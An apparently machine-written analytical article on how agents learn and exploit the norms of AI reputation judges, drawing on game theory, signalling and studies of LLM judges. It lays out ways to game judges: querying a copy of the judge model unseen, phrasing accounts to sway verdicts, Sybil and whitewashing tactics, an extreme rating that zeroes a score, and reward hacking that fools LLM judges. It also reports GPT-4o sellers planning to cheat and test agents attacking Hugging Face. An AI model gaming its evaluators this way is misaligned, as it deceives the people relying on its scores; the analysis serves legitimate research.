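# Strategic manipulation of AI reputation judges by agents who learn the judging norm

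## Reputation, judging norms and the ways to game them

A reputation system gives each member of a group a label or score, which others consult before deciding whom to help, hire or pay. Village gossip and marketplace star ratings are familiar examples. AI systems now do some of the judging, and in some markets they are also judged. In these markets, agents built on language models choose service providers and pay them without a human reviewing the deal. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities registered in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026. An agent in such a market has a reason to learn the rule that determines its label, because it can then aim for a good label without behaving well.

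*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which every merchant is a language model that writes its own product listings. Merchants can win sales by adding false claims about a product, such as "fully waterproof" or "organic". The platform cannot check these claims and sees only how often buyers complain. Because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the platform's star-rating formula ignores complaint rates up to a threshold of about 7.5 percent and deducts reputation for anything above it. A merchant that worked out the threshold could keep inventing attributes, as long as it invented few enough to keep complaints below that level, and its rating would look like an honest seller's.

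The platform's formula is a *judge*, meaning any system that assigns a reputation after observing or reading about an act. The rule it applies is its *judging norm*. It is easier to see what different norms reward by starting with a world much smaller than a marketplace.

### The donation game

In the donation game, two agents meet, and one of them, the donor, can give up an amount *c* to provide the other, the recipient, with a larger benefit *b*. If the donor refuses, nothing changes hands. If everybody helps, an agent who plays each role once has a net gain of *b* − *c*. In any single meeting, though, the donor does better by refusing, and because the same two agents do not meet again, the recipient cannot reward help or punish a refusal.

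Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, sums up indirect reciprocity as "I help those who have helped others". In an experiment he ran with Wedekind, eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms, and a donor could give up 2 francs so that another player received 4. Everyone could see how the recipient had treated earlier players. In seven of the eight groups, players who received money had, on average, a better record of giving than those who received none.

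Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, give an exact condition for this to work among purely self-interested agents. Their agents alternate between the two roles, always with new partners, and value a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. A donor who helps loses *c* now and, if others reward the help, gains *b* in the next round. That gain is worth γ*b* now, so helping is worthwhile when γ ≥ *c*/*b*. Later partners must also be able to find out what the donor did, because when only the two parties see the act, refusing every time is the only equilibrium. Finally, there must be no last round that everyone knows about. Nobody would have a reputation to protect in that round, which would remove the reason to help in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

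### Four judging norms

A record of acts becomes a reputation only once somebody decides which acts count as good. The hard case is a donor who refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation. Theorists separate the decision about how to judge an act from the decision about whom to help. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* calls the first an assessment rule and the second an action rule. A judging norm is only an assessment rule, so it leaves people free to choose how they act on the reputations it assigns.

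Norms differ in how much they take into account. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, set out the usual ranking: a first-order norm considers only the donor's act, a second-order norm also considers the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the reputation that the donor had beforehand. Four numbers are enough to write down any norm of the first or second order. They are the probabilities that the judge labels the donor good after the donor has

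1. helped a good recipient,
2. refused a good recipient,
3. helped a bad recipient,
4. refused a bad recipient.

The examples in the table concern an agent with computing time to lend and a known cheat who asks for some.

| Norm | Vector | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image Score | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Lending to the cheat earns a good label, and turning the cheat away earns a bad one. |
| Simple Standing | (1, 0, 1, 1) | The agent can turn the cheat away and still get a good label; lending would also have been fine. |
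| Shunning | (1, 0, 0, 0) | The agent comes out bad whether it lends or not. |
| Stern Judging | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Turning the cheat away earns a good label, and lending earns a bad one. |

All four norms in the table begin with (1, 0), meaning that helping someone good is good and refusing to help them is bad. If a judge follows that rule and always gives the same verdict in the same situation, only the last two entries can vary. Each must be 0 or 1, so there are exactly four combinations, and the table lists them all. The vector notation comes from *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). Its methods section mistakenly prints the vector of Shunning for Stern Judging, but its verbal definition is correct. The name Stern Judging comes from *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), in which the norm emerged from a model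 of natural selection among groups. The paper attributes the norm's success to its lack of ambiguity.

The entries are probabilities because real judges seldom apply yes-or-no rules in every case. For example, a judge that follows Image Score but excuses half of all refusals to help bad recipients has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0.5).

The fourth entry determines whether a norm allows *justified defection*, in which an agent refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation and the norm excuses or praises the refusal. Simple Standing excuses it and Stern Judging requires it. Under Image Score, refusing to help a cheat damages an agent's reputation as much as refusing to help a recipient in good standing. Theorists mostly regard this as a defect. Of the 4,096 possible norms up to the third order, the "leading eight" stand out for keeping cooperation high and resisting free riders, as Podder, Righi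 and Takács (2021) recount in *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are among the eight, but Image Score is not.

People, however, seem to use something close to Image Score. Milinski describes an experiment in which one player in each group had secret instructions always to refuse help. Other players eventually refused that player in turn, justifiably, but their fellow players then penalised them almost as often as Image Score predicts and far more often than a standing norm would. Milinski attributes this to missing information. To know whether a refusal was justified, one must know the recipient's standing, which depends on whether the recipient's own last refusal was justified, and so on back, so a single gap in the record can make standing impossible to determine. A running total of helps and refusals is still usable with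 a few gaps. An AI judge with a complete log of every act would not face this difficulty, but one that relies on what parties choose to tell it would.

### Public and private reputations

Reputations are *public* when all observers agree about each agent and *private* when each observer holds its own view. The distinction matters a great deal for norms that take the recipient's reputation into account, because disagreements can then spread. Suppose two observers both use Stern Judging, but the first considers a recipient good and the second considers the same recipient bad. If a donor refuses to help that recipient, the first observer labels the donor bad and the second labels it good. When that donor is next a recipient, the observers will also disagree about whoever meets it. Disagreement doesn't spread this way under Image Score, which ignores the recipient's reputation.

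Pires and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated population of 100 agents, with *b* five times *c* and small rates of error, in which everybody adopts the judge's verdicts. With public reputations, donors helped in about 96 percent of meetings under norms near Stern Judging, 75 percent near Simple Standing, 51 percent near Image Score and 24 percent near Shunning. With private reputations the ranking changed: a norm close to Stern Judging produced almost no help, while one close to Image Score kept its moderate level. Pires and colleagues conclude that only norms near Image Score sustain cooperation when reputations are private, whereas *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017) reports that Simple Standing sustains full cooperation in both settings. The 2017 model arranges agents in a ring where they deal with neighbours, while Pires and colleagues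 let everyone interact with everyone, so the two results may not conflict, but the ranking under private reputations remains unsettled.

One AI judge whose labels everybody reads makes reputations public by design. Disagreements can return when there are several judges or locally tuned copies of one model, or when people compute scores differently from the same feedback. ERC-8004, for example, is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain and recording feedback about them. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that its contract stores no official reputation. Whoever wants a score chooses which reviewers and which categories of feedback to average, so two buyers can consult the same public ledger and form different opinions of the same agent.

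### Three kinds of AI judge

A judge can be a language model that reads an account of an act and gives a verdict. Pires and colleagues tested 21 models in this role with 43,200 short prompts describing someone who helps or refuses to help, and asked for one word, "good" or "bad". Investigators have to infer the models' norms from these verdicts, because the norms come from training and nobody wrote them down. Most of the models agree when the recipient is good but disagree when the recipient is bad. The verdicts also change with the names and setting in the account, so an agent facing such a judge can influence the verdict through how the act is described as well as through the act itself.

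A classifier is a statistical model that computes a score from recorded features, such as the share of jobs an agent finished on time, the age of its account, and how often its customers came back. The classifier's norm is the set of weights it gives to those features. An agent that learns the weights can raise its score by improving whichever feature is easiest to improve, even if what the score was supposed to measure stays the same.

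The third sort of judge is a plain formula that aggregates ratings or complaints. Its designers write the norm down, and anyone who has the formula can solve it for the input that gives the desired result. The platform in Yang and colleagues' market deducts, in each round,

*s*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the merchant's complaint rate, τ the threshold, *r* the merchant's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s* and λ constants that set how harsh the deduction is. Say a misled buyer complains with probability *p* and a satisfied buyer with the lower probability *q*. If a merchant misleads a share *H* of its buyers, its expected complaint rate is *pH* + *q*(1 − *H*), and this stays within the threshold as long as

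*H* ≤ (τ − *q*) / (*p* − *q*).

If τ = 7.5 percent and, for illustration, *q* = 5 percent and *p* = 50 percent, the merchant can mislead about one buyer in eighteen without penalty. If buyers trust it so much that only 20 percent of those misled complain, that share rises to one in six. Yang and colleagues included the factor (1 + λ*r*) because trusted sellers attract fewer complaints per lie, but the factor has no effect below the threshold, where it multiplies zero. They report that their formula is robust to sellers who aim to stay just under the threshold. Random variation in complaints does make it risky to stay that close, and setting the threshold only slightly above the honest complaint rate keeps the share of buyers a merchant can mislead without penalty small.

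An average is much easier to manipulate. In ERC-8004, a single rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves an agent with *n* ratings and a mean of *m* to any target mean *t*. Xiong and colleagues apply this to the most-rated agent in their data, which had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its score to zero, and the contract accepts numbers of that size.

### What counts as gaming

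*Gaming* is improving one's assessed reputation without improving the conduct that the reputation stands for. A merchant that drops its false claims because they cost it sales is not gaming, whatever its motives, because it has done what the platform wanted. Yang and colleagues tested for this response by comparing merchants whose reputation fell when they lied with merchants whose reputation the researchers kept high regardless. Those with a fixed high reputation fabricated freely, while the others cut back sharply once a short note, inserted after each fall in their score, prompted them to reconsider what they were doing. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not by itself produce the same self-correcting reasoning, so one should not assume that a language model will act on a norm in its prompt, whether honestly or by gaming it.

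The boundary is less clear when the good conduct is real but lasts only as long as someone is watching. Milinski reports an experiment in which people contributed to a common pool under two pseudonyms and kept one of them in a second game, where others could reward them. They gave much more under the pseudonym they kept. Their contributions did help the group, so a label that records help given would be accurate, but it would be a very poor guide to what the same people do under the other name.

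### What the attacker changes

An agent can improve its label through *its own acts*, by choosing when to behave well, toward whom, and over what stakes. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, ran a market in which the sellers and buyers were copies of GPT-4o and only a public count of thumbs up and thumbs down discouraged cheating. Selling a good product honestly earned 4 dollars, and passing off a poor one as good earned 6. When asked about their plans before each move, all the sellers intended to cheat near the end, as theory predicts when the last round is known, and 43 percent planned to exploit the opening rounds. Plans are weaker evidence than sales, and cheating was far less common than the intention to cheat, with an average of about 46 counterfeit transactions out of 357 per run. These results come from only five runs with one model.

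An agent can also manipulate *its reports about others*. In Zhu and colleagues' version of the donation game, only the donor and recipient see the act, and the recipient tells everyone else. Cooperation collapses if all recipients lie. Zhang and colleagues' design is meant to guard against a buyer who deliberately leaves negative feedback to use up the trust that honest payments depend on.

An agent can also manipulate *the number of its identities*. One party can pose as many (a Sybil attack), or drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one (whitewashing). In Lei and colleagues' study, 63 percent of sellers had this kind of re-entry in mind. Attackers often combine these methods with false reports. ERC-8004 forbids an agent's owner to rate that agent, but it checks only the address that submits the rating, so the owner can rate from a newly funded wallet, as Xiong and colleagues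 note.

Finally, an attacker can change its victim's situation instead of its own record. The aim is framing, which means getting the judge to label an honest agent a defector. Provocation does this by drawing the victim into a real act that the norm condemns. This is easy under Image Score. A known defector asks an honest agent for help, and the honest agent must either pay *c* to someone who will never help anybody or accept a bad label for refusing. The players who turned away Milinski's planted refuser received that bad label, though nobody had meant it as an attack. Checking the facts would not have helped them, because they really had refused.

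## How an agent works out the norm an AI judge applies

Provocation of this kind works only under some norms. If the judge follows Simple Standing, an honest agent that turns away a known defector keeps its good label, and the defector gains nothing. An agent that wants to manipulate its own label or another agent's therefore has a reason to find out which norm the judge applies. In July 2026, AI agents in a computer-security test run by OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's automated scorer worked.

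### Reading a published rule

If the norm is a public formula, an agent can read it. For example, when a buyer averages ratings under ERC-8004, anyone who knows which ratings the buyer includes knows the norm exactly.

An agent may also be able to read the instructions that the operator puts in a language-model judge's prompt, but these are a much poorer guide to the norm the judge applies. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge moves in a game where three players each decide whether to pay into a common pool, which grows and is then shared equally. The prompt gave all three players' reputations and told the model to consider how an action treats people of different standing. It called the two actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not sway the verdict. Both models still approved of paying and disapproved of not paying in almost every combination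 of reputations, which is close to Image Score. An agent that had read the prompt would have expected the other players' reputations to matter much more than they did.

### Questioning a copy of the judge

An agent that knows which model its judge runs on can put cases to another copy of that model and record the verdicts. Pires and colleagues developed this method to study how AI advice might affect human cooperation, but it would work just as well for an agent trying to learn its judge's norm.

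They wrote five versions of a short account in which the model recalls its opinion of a recipient, sees a donor help or refuse that recipient, and then gives its opinion of the donor. They combined each version with every ordered pair of 16 names, typical of men and women from four regions of the world, and with nine variants of the situation, ranging from no detail to a recipient who needs money to eat. Each of the four entries in a norm's vector corresponds to one combination of the donor's action and the recipient's reputation, and has 10,800 prompts, for a total of 43,200. Each entry is the average of the model's valid answers, with "good" counted as 1, "neutral" as 0.5 and "bad" as 0. The table shows the results for nine of the 21 models.

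| Model | Helped good | Refused good | Helped bad | Refused bad | Closest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.030 | Image Score |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.135 | Image Score |
| Phi-4 | 1.000 | 0.029 | 1.000 | 0.529 | Halfway from Image Score to Simple Standing |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.197 | 0.997 | 0.685 | Simple Standing, loosely |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.961 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.007 | Halfway from Image Score to Shunning |
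| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.614 | 0.013 | Between Image Score and Shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.265 | 0.826 | Stern Judging |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.620 | 0.699 | None |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.000 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.835 | None (nearly everyone is good) |

An agent has little to learn when the recipient is good. Nineteen of the 21 models labelled the donor good practically every time for helping, and every model except Llama 2 7B labelled no more than a quarter of refusals good. The models differ widely when the recipient is bad. Gemma 2 27B labelled fewer than 1% of refusals good, while Llama 3.3 70B labelled more than 80% good.

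Even so, 15 of the 21 models gave a good label at least 95 percent of the time for helping a bad recipient. An agent can get a good label from those judges by helping everybody, without knowing the norm. Knowing the norm lets it avoid the cost *c* of helping recipients it could refuse without penalty. This saves the agent almost nothing when Phi-3.5 Mini is the judge, but a good deal when GPT-4o is.

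Verdicts on individual accounts varied widely around these averages. Changing the gender or region that a name suggests shifted the average verdict by up to almost 10 percent, mostly in judgements of refusals. The models were more lenient on average when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. The situation described had a larger effect. When the account named a concrete need and stated the cost and benefit of helping, the models were almost 40 percent less likely to excuse a refusal to help a bad recipient than when it was vague on both points. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small were fairly steady across all these changes, but Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were not.

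Pires and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, where a model gives its most probable answer each time instead of sampling among several. Phi-4's figure of 0.529 therefore means that it excused the refusal in about half of the accounts and condemned it in the others, and it would give much the same verdict on each account if asked again. An agent that knows which account the judge will read needs only one query, and an agent that supplies the account can compare several honest descriptions of the same act before choosing one.

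Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to give a one-word verdict, especially on refusals and on accounts that left out the cost and benefit. Pires and colleagues dropped those answers, so the figures for these two models cover only the cases in which they gave a verdict. A working judge would have to assign a label in the remaining cases too, and the published norm doesn't indicate which one.

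An agent can easily get access to the model a judge uses. Thirteen of the 21 models have open weights, so anyone can download one and question it without the judge's operator being able to notice. The other eight are available through their developers' paid interfaces. But the agent usually doesn't have the judge's prompt, and a prompt can change the norm.

Pires and colleagues measured how much it can change by adding one of four instructions to their accounts:

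- *Universalisation* asked the model to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone formed opinions by the same reasoning.
- *Empathising* asked what the model would have done in the donor's place.
- *Signalling* asked whether the opinion clearly rewards cooperation and discourages its absence.
- *Motivation* pointed out that the opinion could affect whether others help, and gave maximum cooperation as the goal.

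The reported results cover only four models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The motivation instruction moved all four towards Image Score. The signalling instruction made all four harsher on refusals of bad recipients, and the share that Gemini 1.5 Pro excused fell from 70 to 30 percent. The effects of the other two instructions depended on the model. Empathising raised the share of such refusals that Phi-4 excused from 53 to 84 percent, but it made Llama 3.1 8B half as likely to approve of a donor who had helped a good recipient. Under universalisation, Llama 3.1 8B approved of those donors only 2 percent of the time and labelled nearly everyone else bad too. None of the four instructions changed any entry for Qwen 2.5 7B by more than 7 percentage points. An agent that had never seen the judge's prompt could therefore learn a lot from a bare copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, but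 very little from a bare copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

All 21 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer generations have since appeared. Wei and colleagues tested more recent models, which they queried from September to December 2025. Besides the basic prompt, they tried two that supplied background knowledge. One summarised what the leading eight norms have in common. The other described the goal as finding rules that sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and added that withholding help can be an acceptable sanction. With either background, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved less often of contributing to the pool when both other players were bad, and more often of holding back. When only one of the others was bad, they still approved of holding back in only a minority of runs. According to the paper's theory, this case matters most, because the norms that best protect group cooperation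 all let a good player hold back when even one other player is bad.

Both research teams gave models an instruction meant to promote cooperation, but motivation moved the norms towards Image Score, while the background on free riding moved them away from it, probably because only the background mentioned legitimate refusals. An agent that knows what a judge's operator wants, but not how the operator phrased it, may be unable to predict even which way the instruction will move the judge's norm.

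A new model's norm is also hard to predict from those of its predecessors. In most of the model families that Pires and colleagues tested, later and larger versions had moved from Image Score towards Simple Standing, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close to Image Score by default. The trend may not have reversed, because one test used a three-player game with unnamed actions and the other used a story about Alice and Liam.

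### Watching verdicts on others

An agent that can't identify or query the model can still study the labels the model gives to others. Theorists of strategic classification, who study how people adapt to a classifier, also model agents that learn this way. The information these agents need is often public. For example, in Zhu and colleagues' version of the donation game, every message about a donor's conduct goes into a log that all later agents can read.

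Most verdicts in such a log don't help an agent tell norms apart. Suppose an agent has narrowed the possibilities to Image Score, (1, 0, 1, 0), and Simple Standing, (1, 0, 1, 1). The vectors differ only in the last entry, which gives the label for a donor who refuses a bad recipient, so the agent needs verdicts on such donors. If the judge makes errors 1 percent of the time, one of these verdicts is nearly conclusive, because a good label is 99 times as likely under Simple Standing as under Image Score.

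The task is much harder if the judge's norm is a mixture. Suppose the judge labels these refusals good with a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent wants to know which. It can collect *n* verdicts and go with the majority. If the true probability is 0.4, the observed share of good labels has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / *n*), and the agent is wrong when that share comes out above 0.5. For this to happen only 5 percent of the time, 0.5 has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above 0.4, which gives

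*n* = 0.24 × (1.645 / 0.1)² ≈ 65.

The calculation for 0.6 is symmetric, so about 65 verdicts keep the error to 5 percent in each direction. If the two candidates were 0.3 and 0.7, about 15 verdicts would be enough. Several judges are near the middle. Grok 2, Phi-4, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 13B all excused between 40 and 60 percent of refusals of bad recipients.

Collecting 65 relevant verdicts may take a long time. If one recipient in ten is bad and donors always refuse them, the agent has to follow about 650 meetings. In that population it will also never see a verdict on somebody who helped a bad recipient. Without one it can't distinguish Simple Standing from Stern Judging, because the refusals are labeled good under both, or Image Score from Shunning, because they are labeled bad under both. The agent could help a bad recipient itself and see the verdict, but it would lose *c*, and it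 would also get a bad label if the norm is Shunning or Stern Judging.

The figure of 65 also depends on each verdict being an independent draw. A judge running at temperature zero would give nearly the same answer every time it read the same account, so the agent needs verdicts on varied accounts. These accounts should also resemble the ones the judge will read about the agent. The effect of context that Pires and colleagues found suggests that a record full of refusals to feed the hungry would make a judge look stricter about vaguer requests than it is.

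### Fitting a norm without learning it

An agent's behaviour can also come to match a norm without the agent working it out. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model does not need to represent the judge's rule for this to happen.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that contains no solution, and the researchers wanted to predict which of 14 kinds of empty answer would spread first. An empty answer can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiplied the rate at which the model produced each kind by the rate at which the judge accepted it, and by 256, the number of answers in each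 training step. They called the result the answer's exposure.

Suppose the model produces one kind of empty answer 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts it on 60 percent of problems. Its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about three rewards per step. If the model produces another kind only 0.5 percent of the time and the judge accepts it on 90 percent of problems, its exposure is about one. Training should pick up the more common answer first, even though the judge accepts the rarer one on more problems.

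The experiments supported this. An empty answer took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the one with the highest exposure did so first. The answer that the judge accepted most often was the first in only six of those runs. Exposure didn't predict what happened afterwards, though. In some runs, an empty answer that the judge accepted more often later displaced the first.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty answers through an earlier round of training, because the untouched model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Three control runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The result therefore shows which flaw a model learns to exploit when it happens upon several, but provides little evidence of how often models happen upon any. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer was often the only one in its group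 to earn a reward. If the same holds for reputation, an agent trained on its label will start with undeserved ways of getting a good label that it already uses occasionally, and the risk will be greatest where good labels are hard to earn honestly. An auditor might find no plan to game the judge in such an agent's reasoning.

Selection can have the same effect without any training. In Pires and colleagues' simulation, each agent helps everyone, helps nobody, or helps only those with a good reputation. Occasionally an agent considers copying another, and is more likely to do so the more the other has been earning. No agent infers anything about the judge, yet the judge's norm determines how the population eventually behaves. When reputations are public, this copying produces a 96 percent rate of help under norms near Stern Judging and a 24 percent rate under norms near Shunning.

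Most of the 21 models lie between Image Score and Simple Standing, where donors help in 50 to 75 percent of meetings. GPT-4o does worse than its position suggests because it gave a good label to about one in five refusals to help good recipients, which lets free riders keep receiving help. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to Stern Judging, sustains the most help when reputations are public, but Claude 3.5 Haiku does better when they are private. A market in which operators copy the highest-earning agents would select behaviour in much the same way, and could fill up with agents suited to the judge's mistakes even if no one had looked for those mistakes.

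### How long the knowledge lasts and how far it reaches

An agent's knowledge of a norm goes out of date when the operator changes the model. Llama 3.1 8B gave a good label for helping a bad recipient 61 percent of the time and for refusing one 1 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B gave a good label 27 percent of the time for helping and 83 percent of the time for refusing. If the operator switched from the first model to the second, an agent that had learned to help bad recipients for the sake of its label would give up *c* and usually get a bad label.

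A new prompt can do the same even if the model doesn't change. With no added instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged refusing to help a bad recipient favorably 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than helping one, at 62 percent. With the signalling instruction, refusing fell to 30 percent and helping was at 64 percent, which made helping much the safer choice.

How soon an agent notices that something has changed depends on how consistent the judge is. If the judge almost never errs, one unexpected verdict is strong evidence of a change. When verdicts are close to evenly split, the agent may need about 65 more of them, and its label can get worse in the meantime. An agent whose behaviour was shaped by training may have no estimate of the norm to revise, in which case it behaves as before until somebody retrains it.

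On the other hand, learning a norm is more useful to an agent when more judges apply it. If many marketplaces build their judges on the same model and give it similar prompts, an agent can learn the norm for all of them in one round of questioning. A panel of different models would take more work to learn, but because the models nearly agree about good recipients, part of what an agent learns from one will hold for most others.

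Behaviour learned by training against one judge can also carry over to others. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges to imitate the scores of a large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models to score highly with the smaller judges. When the small judge scored without reasoning first, the trained model's scores from that judge kept rising while its scores from the reference judge began to fall, so it had learned only the small judge's weaknesses. When the small judge reasoned before scoring, the trained model also did very well with the reference judge, but it did so through a systematic trick rather than better answers. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. A model with 8 billion parameters won about 90 percent of its creative-writing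 comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on that benchmark, which ranked it above several leading models of the time.

An agent evidently doesn't need to be as capable as the judge it deceives. The trick worked on the reference judge even though Liu and colleagues had added a rule against manipulative answers to its prompt, after noticing in early trials that training tended to produce them. It is less certain how well such a trick would work on other judges. The small reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, so success with the reference judge is not very surprising. GPT-4.1 and the reference judge both come from OpenAI, so judges from unrelated developers would be a harder test.

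## When a good record is evidence of cooperation

An agent that has learned the judging norm can try to build a cooperator's record without being a cooperator. Whether the judge can still tell such an agent from a real cooperator depends mostly on how much each has to give up to build the record.

### The signalling condition

The basic result comes from a labour economics paper, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which considers an employer who can't observe applicants' productivity before hiring them but can see how much education they have. Spence argued that education distinguishes productive applicants only if it costs them less than it costs the others. If it costs everyone the same, everyone responds to the wages on offer by getting the same amount, and the employer learns nothing from it.

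The same reasoning applies to a record of help. Suppose a good name is worth *V* to its holder, and the judge gives one to any agent with *n* acts of help on record. Each act costs a cooperator *k* and an imitator *K*. The record separates them if it is worth building for the cooperator but not for the imitator:

*nk* ≤ *V* < *nK*.

Let *V* = 10, *k* = 1 and *K* = 3. A cooperator will perform up to ten acts for a good name. An imitator will perform three, since 3*K* = 9 is less than *V*, but not four, since 4*K* = 12 is more. Any requirement from four to ten acts therefore separates them. Both get a good name if the requirement is three or fewer, and neither does if it is eleven or more.

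If the imitator finds a way to cut its cost per act to 1, no *n* works for the judge, because *n* must be at most 10 for cooperators to take part and greater than 10 for imitators to stay out. Asking for a longer record doesn't help, since any length that deters imitators also deters cooperators.

A smaller cut in the imitator's cost also does harm. If *K* falls from 3 to 2, the judge must require at least six acts instead of four to keep imitators out, which raises each cooperator's cost of earning the label from 4 to 6.

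Within the range that works, cooperators give up more to build a longer record, but it gives the judge no extra information. Spence found the same in his example, where productive workers need half as much effort as others to get the same education. Any requirement within a certain range sorts the workers correctly, so employers' experience confirms whichever one they use. If the two groups are equal in size, everyone would be better off if nobody signalled and all workers earned the average wage. That conclusion only partly applies to reputation, because education in Spence's example makes nobody more productive, whereas every act of help on an agent's record gave somebody a benefit *b*.

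### Where the difference in cost comes from

In the donation game, helping costs every donor the same amount *c*, but the net cost could be higher for an imitator than for a cooperator if the cooperator cares about the recipient. Suppose *c* = 3 and the recipient gains *b* = 5. If the cooperator values each unit of the recipient's gain at 0.4 of a unit of its own, its net cost is 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, while an indifferent agent's is 3.

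Skill can also make a good record easier for some agents to build than for others. A competent provider might finish a job at the first attempt where an incompetent one needs three. But a record built this way is evidence of competence, and a competent cheat can build it as easily as a competent honest agent. For the same reason, Spence notes that a characteristic may signal ability for some jobs and not for others. According to *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021), people judge others on both their ability and their willingness to confer benefits. A record may be good evidence of only one of these.

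An imitator can give up less if the record counts acts without regard to their size. For example, if lending a minute of computing time counts as much as lending a day, the imitator can lend minutes. Small favours can still be evidence if the judge requires enough of them. If every favour in the example were a tenth of the size, a requirement of between 34 and 100 favours would still separate the two types. The test fails when the judge asks for four favours, expecting large ones, and an imitator does four small ones, giving up only 1.2 in total.

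The value of a good name can also differ between agents. Giardini and colleagues note that signals can stay honest even when costs are equal, because honest signallers benefit more from them. With reputations, cheats may benefit more, since they can use the trust that comes with a good name to take more than an honest agent would earn. In Lei and colleagues' market, passing off a poor product paid 50% more than selling a good one. If a good name is worth 10 to a cooperator and 30 to a cheat, and their costs per act are still 1 and 3, both are willing to perform ten acts, so again no *n* separates them.

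### Costly acts and cheap words

The condition can hold even if cooperators lose nothing by helping, as long as imitators would lose enough by doing the same. Biologists long debated the related handicap principle, which holds that honest signals must burden the sender. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, explain that later game-theoretic models contradicted this principle, and that signals stay honest because of what cheaters could lose.

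Unchecked claims don't meet the condition because cheats can make them as easily as anyone else. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the example of managers who pay dividends, despite the additional tax, to show that their firm is highly profitable. They could announce high profits without paying the tax, but so could the managers of a struggling firm.

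A claim can become evidence if somebody checks it and liars are penalized. If a check exposes a liar with probability *p* and the liar then loses *F*, liars lose *pF* on average. To deter lying, this loss has to exceed *V*, the gain from lying. With *V* = 10 and *F* = 50, the chance of exposure must be above one in five.

A judge that reads about acts can confuse an agent's account of an act with evidence of the act itself. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found experimentally that agents' accounts of their own work swayed language-model judges, and that instructions to the judge reduced the effect but did not remove it. To the extent that a judge accepts such accounts, an imitator needs little more effort per act than it takes to write a description, and a long record of successes is weak evidence of anything.

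### A judge that expects agents to adapt

Research on strategic classification looks at the problem from the judge's side and asks which rule to choose when agents will adapt to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant:

1. The Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which assigns 1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features.
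2. The Contestant, who starts with features *x*, can change them to *y* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. The Jury applies *f* to *y*.

The Contestant's payoff is *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Going from rejection to acceptance raises *f* by 2, so a Contestant facing rejection changes its features from *x* to *y* if *y* would be accepted and *c*(*x*, *y*) is less than 2. The Jury's payoff is the probability that its verdict is correct for the original features *x*. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody reads to improve their child's chance of admission.

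Suppose an agent deserves a good label from a reputation judge if it has completed at least 50 jobs. A good label raises the agent's payoff by 2, and each job it fakes lowers that payoff by 0.1. An agent will fake up to 19 jobs to get the label, because faking 20 would cancel the whole gain. If the judge requires 50 jobs on record, every agent with at least 31 real jobs gets a good label. If the judge requires 69, an agent with 50 real jobs can still gain by faking 19 more, but an agent with 49 would have to fake 20, so the judge labels every agent correctly.

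The judge achieves this by making agents with 50 to 68 real jobs also fake some. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), too, people who are fully qualified, and whom the judge could identify as qualified, must make an extra effort because others might game the rule.

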